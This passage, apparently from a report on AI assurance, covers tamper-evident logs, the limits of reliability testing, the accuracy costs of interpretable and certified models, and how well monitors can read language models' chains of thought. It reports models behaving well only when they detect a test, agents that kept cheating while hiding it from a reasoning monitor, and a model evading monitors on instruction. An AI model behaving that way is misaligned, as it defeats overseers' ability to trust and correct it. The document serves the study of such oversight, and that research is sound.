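If someone later changes the blood sugar in entry 3, h₃ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. A company that controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating those hashes, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider. It could then rewrite only the entries made since the last hash it sent without being detected.

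Hashes do not show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded every action. Guda and colleagues number the entries so that a missing one leaves a gap. Their proof that a log is complete also assumes that agents can reach outside tools only through the point where the logging happens. This constrains the design of the whole system, although the network inside it can have any architecture. Before a decision takes effect, a program checks that the log contains all the necessary evidence and sends the case to a person if anything is missing.

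Even with these controls, the credit system resolved about four in five cases on the same day, whereas the earlier, partly manual process typically took two to three days. American bank regulators revised their main guidance on models in April 2026, but it excludes generative and agentic AI and does not yet set comparable requirements.

### The limit of testing

The main objection is that nobody can run enough tests to show that a very dangerous failure is rare enough. If a system has a probability p of failing in any hour, its chance of running for n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a system with rate p would have at most a 5% chance of completing it:

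(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure in a single unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units running at once. Fixing faults during testing does not help enough. Extrapolating from six real programs, they estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

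Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did similar calculations for automated cars in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles of test driving needed at 95% confidence:

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no failures, that the rate is no higher than for human drivers | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
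| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of showing that a car 20% safer than human drivers really is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the first distance in the deaths column and about 500 years to cover the last. The safer the cars are, the fewer deaths there are to count, so it takes longer to measure their death rate precisely.

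### Field data, limited exposure and safeguards

One answer is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths because seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from being fatal. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, and estimated that a year of driving by 100 cars could be enough to show that they crash no more often than human drivers. The weakness is the assumption that automated cars crash in similar ways to human-driven ones. A car that rarely crashed but failed to brake when it did could have a low crash rate but a high death rate.

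Companies can also learn from cars already in service. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had covered more than 270 million miles in five American cities by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The second reduction amounts to 55 crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap too large to be due to chance.

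The evidence on deaths alone is more limited. Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that a car with half the human death rate would need to drive about 1.1 billion miles to have the same 80% chance of showing an improvement. The results also apply only where the taxis drive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts pointed to the taxis' use of pre-mapped urban roads, so the figures are little evidence of how they would perform on a snowy mountain pass.

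When a company collects evidence in the field, it also puts the public at risk. Regulators can limit that risk by starting with low speeds, few vehicles or trained supervisors. After n hours without a failure, the company can claim a failure rate below 3/n per hour. If it then doubles its total experience by running for another n hours, it can expect up to 3/n × n = 3 failures at that rate. Doubling in stages is therefore reasonable only if people could tolerate about three failures in the next stage, which may be true of scratched bumpers but not of airliner crashes.

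Kalra and Paddock recommend that regulators plan from the start to revise their rules, using pilot studies and scheduled safety reviews. They could then widen the permitted conditions as the evidence grows.

**Independent safeguards.** Engineers can also divide an untestable target into testable parts. If a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and an independent backup misses one such error in 100,000, the combined failure rate is one in a billion hours. Showing this takes about 30,000 hours of testing for the network and 300,000 trials for the backup.

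The calculation works only if the backup is no more likely to fail when the network does. If the backup also failed in 1% of the network's errors, perhaps because fog obscured both cameras' views, the combined rate would be one in a million hours, a thousand times higher than calculated. Butler and Finelli consider independence the critical assumption, and they think testing cannot confirm it for failure rates this low. They describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Two networks trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs too.

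A safer backup either works on a different principle, as a radar or mechanical limit does, or is a run-time monitor simple enough for engineers to prove correct. Using such a backup brings back some design rules. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practical only if engineers design a system with proof in mind, and that reliability analysis requires a system with few interacting parts. These rules would constrain the system around a network but could leave the network's own design unrestricted.

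### Which systems suit this approach

Tests and records work best when a system does a narrow job, its errors soon become visible and no single error is catastrophic. A network that flags scans for a radiologist meets these conditions well if the hospital follows up its patients. Driverless taxis in mapped cities meet them fairly well, because crashes are easy to count and happen often enough to compare. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* similarly finds the case against medical black boxes that act on their own convincing, but not the case against all unexplained medical AI.

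How often a program receives input also affects how long testing takes. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 16 months of testing could show that a program meets their extreme target if it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. They thought this optimistic, since programs that receive input so rarely usually take longer to run, and someone has to check every answer. For an AI system that plans a patient's treatment once a day, finding millions of realistic cases with known correct answers would probably be harder than running the tests.

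Flight controls are poorly suited to being judged on tested behaviour and records alone, because they make many decisions a second and one failure can kill hundreds of people. Being able to withdraw a system is little help if its first serious failure is a disaster. For these systems, test results need support from proofs, simple backups or limits on what the network can do.

The approach is weakest for models that may behave differently when tested. The 3/p rule holds only if test cases resemble real use in every way that affects the outcome. If a model can distinguish the two and behaves well only on inputs it classifies as tests, a million clean results are almost no evidence of how it behaves in real use. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing records of tests from records of real use, compared with 0.92 for people and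 0.5 for guessing.

Logs from real use let an auditor examine what the model did when it had no reason to suspect a test. Developers would have to keep the logs where the model could not alter them, and an auditor would still find some harmful acts too late to reverse them. Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect a hidden, deceptive aim, and that it is necessary where no other evidence is reliable. They would still refuse to approve a model on internal evidence alone.

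## What transparent design costs specialised models

Design rules are hardest to defend if readable and provable models make more mistakes than opaque ones. London suspects they often do, while Rudin expects only a small gap in accuracy when the data are noisy. Researchers have measured this gap for many single-task models, and its size depends heavily on the kind of data.

### Tables of measurements

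Hospital, bank and engineering records are often tables, with a row for each case and a column for each measurement. The main opaque alternatives to readable models on such data are neural networks and boosted trees. A boosted tree model adds up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common kinds of machine-learning model on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. There could still be a gap on average, and a larger benchmark, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), found one. It selected 51 of 1,053 datasets, ran 16 kinds of model on them and rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess. A 400-point lead means a model should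 beat its rival on about ten datasets out of eleven.

| Model | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pair terms (EBM) | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| Neural network (RealMLP) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |

"Combined" means a weighted average of several tuned versions of the same kind of model. At default settings, the additive model and LightGBM are practically tied. After tuning, LightGBM should beat the additive model on about 77% of datasets. With both tuning and combining, RealMLP should beat the additive model on about 83%.

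The combined additive model loses often, but usually by a small amount. Elo scores count wins but don't measure their size. Erickson and colleagues also report how much lower the best model's error was on each dataset. On average, it was 14.4% lower than the additive model's and 6.4% lower than RealMLP's. For yes-or-no questions, they measure error as 1 − AUC, where AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. If the additive model had an AUC of 0.900, a rival with 14.4% less error would have an AUC of 0.914.

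Decision trees and linear models can lose much more. *XNNTab* (2025) compares them with opaque models on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds the cases in every class with few false alarms. Decision trees scored between 0.015 and 0.19 below XGBoost, with a median gap of 0.042. Linear models came within 0.04 of XGBoost on three datasets but did far worse on three others, in one case scoring 0.358 against 0.974. The paper also introduces a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its learned features easier to describe. It never scored more than 0.001 below an ordinary neural network. However, its readability depends on those descriptions being accurate, which is less of a worry with a short decision tree.

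The search method also matters for decision trees, as it did for Rudin's rule lists. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) compares shortcut ("greedy") and full searches on 109 real datasets. It finds that a greedy program with a depth limit fails to recover the best tree even when it has more data. A regulator who judged small trees by the greedy method would overestimate how much accuracy they lose.

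### Medical records

Caruana and colleagues, whose additive model exposed the asthma problem, also measured its accuracy against opaque models on two hospital tasks. These are the AUC scores:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Boosted trees | 0.85 | 0.78 |

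The additive model matched or slightly beat the opaque models, and only logistic regression fell clearly behind on both tasks. The researchers in the 1990s project gave up much more performance to get a model they could read. On one of their datasets, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. A hospital today could use an additive model with curves as a middle option between those two.

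The comparison is from 2015 and does not include recent neural networks. On the second task, the model that tied with boosted trees needed more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read in full. Both columns measure accuracy on old records, where keeping the asthma effect improves accuracy, so a small lead for either side is weak evidence about safety.

### Images

Networks that sort images through named concepts or stored examples have a harder task, because they must first find something meaningful in the pixels. Koh and colleagues compared their concept bottleneck models with standard networks on two tasks. The bottleneck models were slightly better at grading knee X-rays, with a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 in the grade, compared with 0.44 for the standard network. They were worse on photographs of 200 bird species, where the standard network misidentified about 17% of birds, compared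 with 20% for a bottleneck model whose two parts were trained together and 24% for one whose parts were trained separately. Training the parts together gives information more chance to leak past the concept names, so some of the recovered accuracy may have come from making the model less readable. ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a photograph with stored examples, was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than matching standard networks on the same birds.

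*Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines the benefit of letting a person correct a model's concepts as

gain = accuracy after corrections − accuracy before corrections

with a limit on how many concepts the user may change. In simulations the gain can be large, as it was for Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a network that classifies an image from a written caption. For the 20 most often confused classes in each dataset, adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers. But the researchers took that concept from a list for the correct class, so they simulated a helper who already knew what would point to the right answer.

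Real users gain less from correcting concepts. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), volunteers tried to tell two species of sparrow apart with help from a model that was right on 80% of the photographs. Volunteers who saw only the model's answer were right 79% of the time. Those who could also see and change its concepts reached 83%, or 86% excluding the third who never changed anything. The volunteers who made changes chose to do so, so they may have been more careful from the start. Even so, a user who corrects concepts can apparently make up for a loss of a few points of accuracy, like the one on bird photographs.

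### Provable robustness

Certified training has the clearest drawback. Researchers usually test it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered photographs that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which a program can prove that no change to the photograph within a stated limit would alter the answer.

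*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained and tuned the main methods on the same network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) adds a newer method, CC-Dist, in which the network also learns from a second network that resists attacks well. The limits below are the most that each colour value may change.

| Training | Standard accuracy, limit 2/255 | Certified accuracy, limit 2/255 | Standard accuracy, limit 8/255 | Certified accuracy, limit 8/255 |
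|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | not reported | 91.3% | not reported |
| On attacked photographs | 88.7% | about 0% | 78.7% | about 0% |
| Certified (MTL-IBP) | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| Certified (CC-Dist) | 81.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |

Certified training lowers standard accuracy by about 10 to 12 percentage points at the smaller limit and about 36 at the larger one. Most of this loss comes from the need to prove robustness rather than from robustness itself. A network trained on attacked photographs lost fewer than three points at the smaller limit and still withstood known attacks on 72% of photographs. Its certified accuracy was about zero because the verification program could not finish a proof for any of the first ten photographs within 1,000 seconds each. The tests therefore can't show whether a better attack would defeat that network.

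*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains why certified training reduces accuracy. This training lowers an upper bound on the worst possible error, and the bound grows looser with every layer. In the taxiing example, simple bounds allowed a steering correction of 2 degrees although the network never exceeded 1. Training with those bounds would penalise the network for an error it could not make, and reducing that penalty would remove useful behaviour. The best current methods mix real attacks with loose bounds to reduce this effect.

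**Networks with bounded sensitivity.** Another approach builds a limit on sensitivity into every layer, so that a certificate needs no separate proof. If L is the network's Lipschitz constant, the answer can't change as long as the input moves by less than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2)

With scores of 3.0 and 2.5 and L = 1, this distance is about 0.35, or 90/255. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that computing the certificate takes only one run of the network, and stresses that it proves the answer is stable, not that it is right. For example, a network that confidently mistakes a lorry for a car still gets a certificate for that answer.

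The largest of these networks have nearly closed the gap on CIFAR-10. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports 92.7% standard accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy for a network with 512 million parameters. Its certificate covers changes up to a total distance of 36/255, calculated by squaring the changes to all 3,072 colour values, adding them up and taking the square root. This limit is weaker in one respect, because changing every value by 2/255 gives a distance of about 111/255, roughly three times the limit. The network also needed artificially generated images for training, and unconstrained networks first trained on larger collections have exceeded 99% accuracy.

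On ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters reached 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. ResNet-50, an ordinary network from 2015 with about 26 million parameters, reaches about 76% standard accuracy. Transformers are further behind because ordinary attention has no limit on its sensitivity to changes in its input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as strong as those for older image networks.

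### Why the gap differs

Doctors already understand an input such as blood pressure, so an additive model can give it its own curve without losing much accuracy. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models fall behind when the answer depends on many inputs acting together. Images are an extreme case. Knee X-rays may have been easier than bird photos for concept bottleneck models because radiologists already grade arthritis from a short list of findings, so the concepts cover most of what the grade depends on.

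The amount of training data affects additive models and networks with bounded sensitivity differently. Additive models have competed well on small tables, where a flexible network can easily learn chance patterns. That advantage may be shrinking. On the 33 TabArena datasets with no more than 10,000 training rows and 500 columns, TabPFNv2, a neural network pretrained for tabular data, led the other single models by a wide margin. Networks with bounded sensitivity benefit from more data. Adding generated photographs raised the certified accuracy of one LipNeXt network from 73.2% to 79.2% without changing its size. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

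Tuning can create a gap between models or narrow one. Testing 200 alternative settings raised LightGBM's Elo score by 244 points and the additive model's by 34, so a study that used default settings would report a tie. Mao and colleagues found that tuning narrowed the gap among certified methods. At the smaller limit, the newest method's lead over the oldest in certified accuracy fell from 10.4 points in published results to 8.4 after careful tuning of both.

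This affects Rudin's milder rule, which would make a company report how well readable models do on the same task. A company could satisfy it with a carelessly tuned decision tree. A workable rule would need to set the search effort for both the readable models and the company's own, and require several kinds of readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models and short formulas did best at predicting a number. For choosing between two classes, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's properties did not help predict which would do best.

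### Costs other than accuracy

**Expert labelling.** Bogani and colleagues' model for two sparrow species used only six concepts, but its concept detectors learned from 28,470 labels. At ten seconds a label, a specialist would need about 79 hours to produce them. Annotators of that bird collection had described each species rather than each photograph, which takes less work but means that a bird seen from behind could be labelled as having a striped breast. The researchers therefore had to check by hand the photographs they showed to volunteers.

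**Delay.** Some readable methods take longer to train, especially those that search for the smallest possible model. Billa and colleagues call this extra time the "interpretability tax". It delays the builder but not the user. In TabArena, a tuned additive model took 0.02 seconds to score 1,000 cases, compared with 0.33 seconds for tuned LightGBM and about 10 seconds for the combined RealMLP. Proofs can take far longer. The tests of CC-Dist allowed up to 600 seconds per photograph, and at that rate 10,000 photographs would take 69 days on one machine. Such delays are acceptable before approval but not in a moving car. A network with bounded sensitivity, however, can issue a certificate with every answer.

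Suppose a car switched to a safe fallback whenever it had no proof that its camera network's answer was stable. With CC-Dist's results at the smaller limit, the network would be right on 81.6% of images but provably right on only 64.4%. On about 17% of images, then, the car might slow down or stop even though the network was right. If these false alarms were frequent, they would burden passengers and other drivers in a way the accuracy figures don't measure.

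### When the less accurate model does better

Readability can also prevent errors if people use it to catch the model's mistakes. Consider a hypothetical screening programme with 5,000 sick patients, where an opaque model misses 500 and a readable one misses 600. Doctors then review the results. If they catch none of the opaque model's misses, the readable model leads to fewer missed patients overall when they catch more than 100 of its 600 misses, or about 17%.

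Doctors would probably catch some of the opaque model's misses too, since they can look at the patient as well as the score. If they catch a share q of them, the share they must catch with the readable model is

r > 1 − (500/600) × (1 − q)

| Share of the opaque model's misses caught | Patients still missed | Share of the readable model's misses that doctors must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | more than 17% |
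| 20% | 400 | more than 33% |
| 50% | 250 | more than 58% |
| 80% | 100 | more than 83% |

The required lead shrinks from 17 percentage points to about 3 as the doctors get better at working without explanations. Bogani and colleagues' other experiment, in which volunteers looked for fraudulent emails, suggests what real figures might be. When the model was wrong, volunteers who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, and those who also saw its concepts were right 68%. At those rates, 225 patients would go undetected with the opaque model and 192 with the readable one. But volunteers can read an email for themselves more easily than most doctors can verify a faint shadow on a scan.

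The two models' misses may also overlap. If 450 of the sick patients have tumours that neither model nor any doctor can see, the readable model has only 150 misses that doctors could catch. Doctors would then have to find more than 100 of those 150, or 67%, even if they caught none of the opaque model's misses.

Reviewing also takes doctors' time and can cause false alarms. Suppose the programme screens 100,000 people, and the readable model clears 90,000 healthy people but misses 600 patients. Doctors can find those 600 only by checking all 90,600 negative results, which takes 1,510 hours at one minute each. If they wrongly recall 1% of the healthy people, they cause 900 false alarms, about nine for each patient they need to find to break even.

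A hospital could settle the question by having the same doctors use both models on new patients and counting how many sick patients each model misses, how many of those the doctors catch, and how many correct results the doctors overturn. The accuracy benchmarks measure only the first of these, usually on old data.

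## What transparent design costs large language models

A general-purpose language model has no short list of meaningful inputs and no single task, so its developers cannot replace it with a scorecard or an additive model. They can try to make the network itself readable, but at present that takes far too much computing for a leading model. They can also leave the layers opaque and keep the reasoning in text. This seems to take much less computing, but evidence from 2026 suggests that overseers also learn less from it.

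### Language models built to be readable

A neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to thousands of others, which is one reason a single weight can contribute to many behaviours. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025) describes a way to train transformers in which almost every weight is zero. After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero, until about one in a thousand remains in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections tends to develop a single recognisable function.

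The researchers then looked for the circuits behind small coding tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many components as they could while the model still gave the right answer. In the circuit for quotation marks, one early neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Much later in the network, an attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the same method found in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

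A circuit this small can help an auditor predict failures. In another task, the model had to decide whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a nested list. Its circuit estimated how deeply the list was nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and mislead the model, and it did. An auditor with only black-box access might have needed many tries to find this weakness.

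The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of equal ability, in training and in use. If an ordinary model takes 30 days to train, an equally capable sparse model would take 8 to 82 years on the same machines. Some of the extra computing is due to the hardware, because AI chips are designed to multiply full tables of numbers and save little time when most entries are zero, so better chips or software might reduce it. The models are also tiny, and Gao has said they are at most as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI built in 2018. The team could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights.

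Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small translators that convert each model's activations into the other's. Researchers could then study a behaviour in the sparse model and test their explanation on the ordinary one. The results are preliminary. If the method worked on large models, it would mostly help those who want to inspect a model's internals without restricting its design, since the model in use would keep its ordinary architecture.

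**Concept layers.** Guide Labs, an American start-up, took a cheaper route with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that it released in February 2026. Near the end of the network, the model has to express its internal state as a mixture of about 33,000 concepts that people have named, about 100,000 more that it found during training, and a remainder. The score for each possible next word is then a sum:

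score = Σₖ (strength of concept k × weight of concept k for that word) + remainder

This design combines the concept bottleneck from image networks with the arithmetic of an additive model. An auditor can see how much each concept contributed to a word, and a user can turn a concept down and see how the output changes.

Guide Labs says the model reaches about 90% of the capability of comparable models with less training data. It trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens, while Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size used about 15 trillion. At this size, a concept layer seems to carry a much smaller penalty than sparse weights. It also reveals less about how the model works, because the layers that determine how strongly each concept applies remain opaque. Somebody has to name the 100,000 discovered concepts afterwards, and an auditor would need 550 hours to review the 33,000 already named concepts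 at one minute each. The model is also much smaller than frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters.

Neuro-symbolic designs use conventional software with explicit rules for part of the reasoning. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, a language model suggested extra points and lines to draw, and a rule-based program worked out the proof, every step of which a person can check. The system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its design improved both readability and performance, but geometry already has precise rules. If a patient says she feels faint after meals, a network still has to translate her words into symbols. If the translation is wrong, the rule-based program can reach a wrong conclusion even though it applies every rule correctly.

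### What models gain by reasoning without text

Keeping the reasoning in text is a looser constraint, and how much it limits a model depends on how much better the model would do if it could reason in its internal numbers, which is called latent reasoning. Meta's latent-reasoning design, COCONUT, was one of the first to allow a direct comparison. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained the same small model, GPT-2, to reason either in text or in latent steps. A latent step takes roughly as much computing as a written token, so the number of steps is a fair guide to how much computing each method uses.

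| Test | Accuracy with text | Steps with text | Accuracy with latent reasoning | Steps with latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 42.9% | 25 | 34.1% | 8 |
| Simple chains of logic | 98.8% | 93 | 99.8% | 9 |
| Logic that needs planning | 77.5% | 49 | 97.0% | 14 |

On the logic tests, reasoning in text took three to ten times as much computation as latent reasoning and gave answers that were slightly to much worse, depending on the test. In mathematics, the latent model used about a third of the computation, but its accuracy was nearly nine percentage points lower. The planning result should most worry supporters of readable text, because they expect that a dangerous model would have to write out its reasoning to plan at length. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the researchers trained it specially for these narrow tests. A tenfold saving on simple logic puzzles is weak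 evidence of how much an agent that spends a day repairing software would save.

Looped models have come closer to commercial scale. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) found that a small stack of layers looped several times nearly matched an ordinary model with the same total number of layers, counting each repeat, on a range of reasoning problems. The two models do about the same amount of computing per token, but the looped one has far fewer weights to store, so it mainly saves memory.

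Results from Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance and its collaborators, support the same conclusion. Its largest model has 2.6 billion parameters and matches ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many tests. But it loops four times, so each token takes about as much computing as in an ordinary model with 4 × 2.6 = 10.4 billion parameters, and the advantage mostly disappears when models are compared at equal computing per token.

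According to Fortune (2026), looping can considerably reduce the computing a model needs for each prompt. That could be true even if the computing per token stays the same, because a model that does more within its layers may need to write fewer tokens. To estimate its own monitorability tax, a company would therefore have to compare the total computing needed to finish a task, including every written token. Most published comparisons cover small models or computing per token, so they don't yet show what a leading developer gives up by staying with text.

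Developers can also make models easier to monitor without changing the architecture. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that models are generally easier to monitor when they reason at greater length. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's performance and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing overall. For example, if the smaller model costs a third as much per token but writes six times as many tokens, the developer pays twice as much for the same answer. Users also wait longer, which matters more in air traffic control than in an overnight coding job.

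An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, used "monitorability tax" for a different sacrifice. It describes rewarding agents for reasoning that a monitor approved of. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with too much of it they kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. Because it is hard to tell when this has happened, developers may have to avoid training on the chain of thought at all and give up the early benefits.

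### Why better text prediction reduces the need to write

All these estimates assume that a model allowed to reason only in text will continue to need that text to reason. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues examined this assumption across the whole process of building a model, using two proxies for monitorability. One was how much a model can do without a chain of thought. The other was controllability, the degree to which a model can shape its chain of thought when told to, for instance by writing it only in lower-case letters. High scores on either are bad for an overseer, who has nothing to read if a model can solve a problem without writing, and may be misled if a model that can easily change the form of its reasoning can also change what the reasoning reveals.

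The two proxies responded to different causes:

| Change in how a model is built | Effect |
|---|---|
| Better text prediction in the first stage of training | More reasoning without text |
| Some changes in architecture | More reasoning without text |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on text written by models | Can increase controllability |

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity:

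perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

Lower perplexity might go with more hidden reasoning because working out an answer internally can improve a model's predictions. If the training text contains "17 × 24 = 408", a model that can calculate the product within its layers will give "408" a higher probability than one that can only predict that some number should follow. Training rewards every such improvement without requiring any written steps.

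draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathered evidence in December that the perplexity of a base model, the version that exists after this first stage, is strongly correlated with what later versions can do without a chain of thought. The post adds that changes in architecture such as looping can raise this ability further, and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has. A correlation can't show that prediction itself is the cause, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have had more training. For an overseer it hardly matters which of these is responsible, because developers pursue them all together.

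This finding is a problem for rules on architecture. A limit on opaque serial depth would restrict loops and latent steps, but two models with the same depth can differ greatly in how much useful work they do within it. A regulator could stop the improvement that comes from better prediction only by limiting how good models become at their main training task. The monitorability tax would then be close to the whole value of a better model, and no developer would accept that voluntarily.

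Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect, and neither measures whether a monitor catches misbehaviour. A model that could solve a problem within its layers may still write out the solution. Pachocki and colleagues nevertheless base their forecast that scaling will make models harder to monitor on these results. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, who test leading models before release, find that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

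### The monitorability score

To measure monitorability directly, researchers give a model tasks in which they know what it did and ask a second model, the monitor, to work it out. *Monitoring Monitorability* scores the result as

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor that flags 90% of the runs in which an agent cheated and does not flag 80% of the honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Multiplying the rates stops a useless monitor from scoring well. A monitor that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 but a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25.

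The score does not depend on how common the behaviour is, which makes models easier to compare but can mislead someone planning a real monitoring system. If one run in 1,000 involves sabotage, a monitor with a score of 0.72 and the rates above would probably catch it, but would also raise about 200 false alarms per 1,000 runs. Someone would have to investigate them all or build a second, more selective monitor.

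The tests establish the truth in three ways. In some, researchers change one thing, such as adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, so the monitor can try to identify the steps the model must have taken. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the output that researchers can check, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Each test can be run with a monitor that is given only the chain of thought, only the model's actions, or both.

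### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, for most reasoning lengths, monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on average with Astra than with Sol. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse. Monitors that saw only actions did better, although in some tests this was because the monitor had made mistakes about Sol, not because Astra was more transparent.

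Most of the decline in monitorability came from how little Astra writes. Its chains of thought are shorter than Sol's, are more often empty, and more often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap mostly closed. It remained in a few tests, including one in which a patient's opinion changed the model's answers to health questions but the chain of thought gave some other medical reason. The shorter reasoning that caused most of the decline also saves money for companies that pay by the token.

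The UK's AI Security Institute separately tested Astra on mathematics competition problems, without letting the models write any reasoning. It measured difficulty by time horizon, the length of problem that a model solves half the time.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon without written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Controllability (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
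| Controllability, chains of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The time horizon is more than eight times longer, but the institute warns that the estimate may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training. The controllability figures differ because the two organisations ran different tests. In an earlier study of 13 reasoning models, OpenAI found none above 15.4% and called this good news for monitoring. The institute could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases.

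OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, chiefly those that read only its chain of thought. But another experiment supports the case for architectures that force a model to write out its reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra coding work along with a secret mathematics problem that it could solve only by writing between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra often solved the problem, but a monitor that read everything noticed every time. When a task exceeded what the layers could do alone, Astra still had to write out its reasoning, and that reasoning was still recognisable. However, fewer tasks now exceed that limit.

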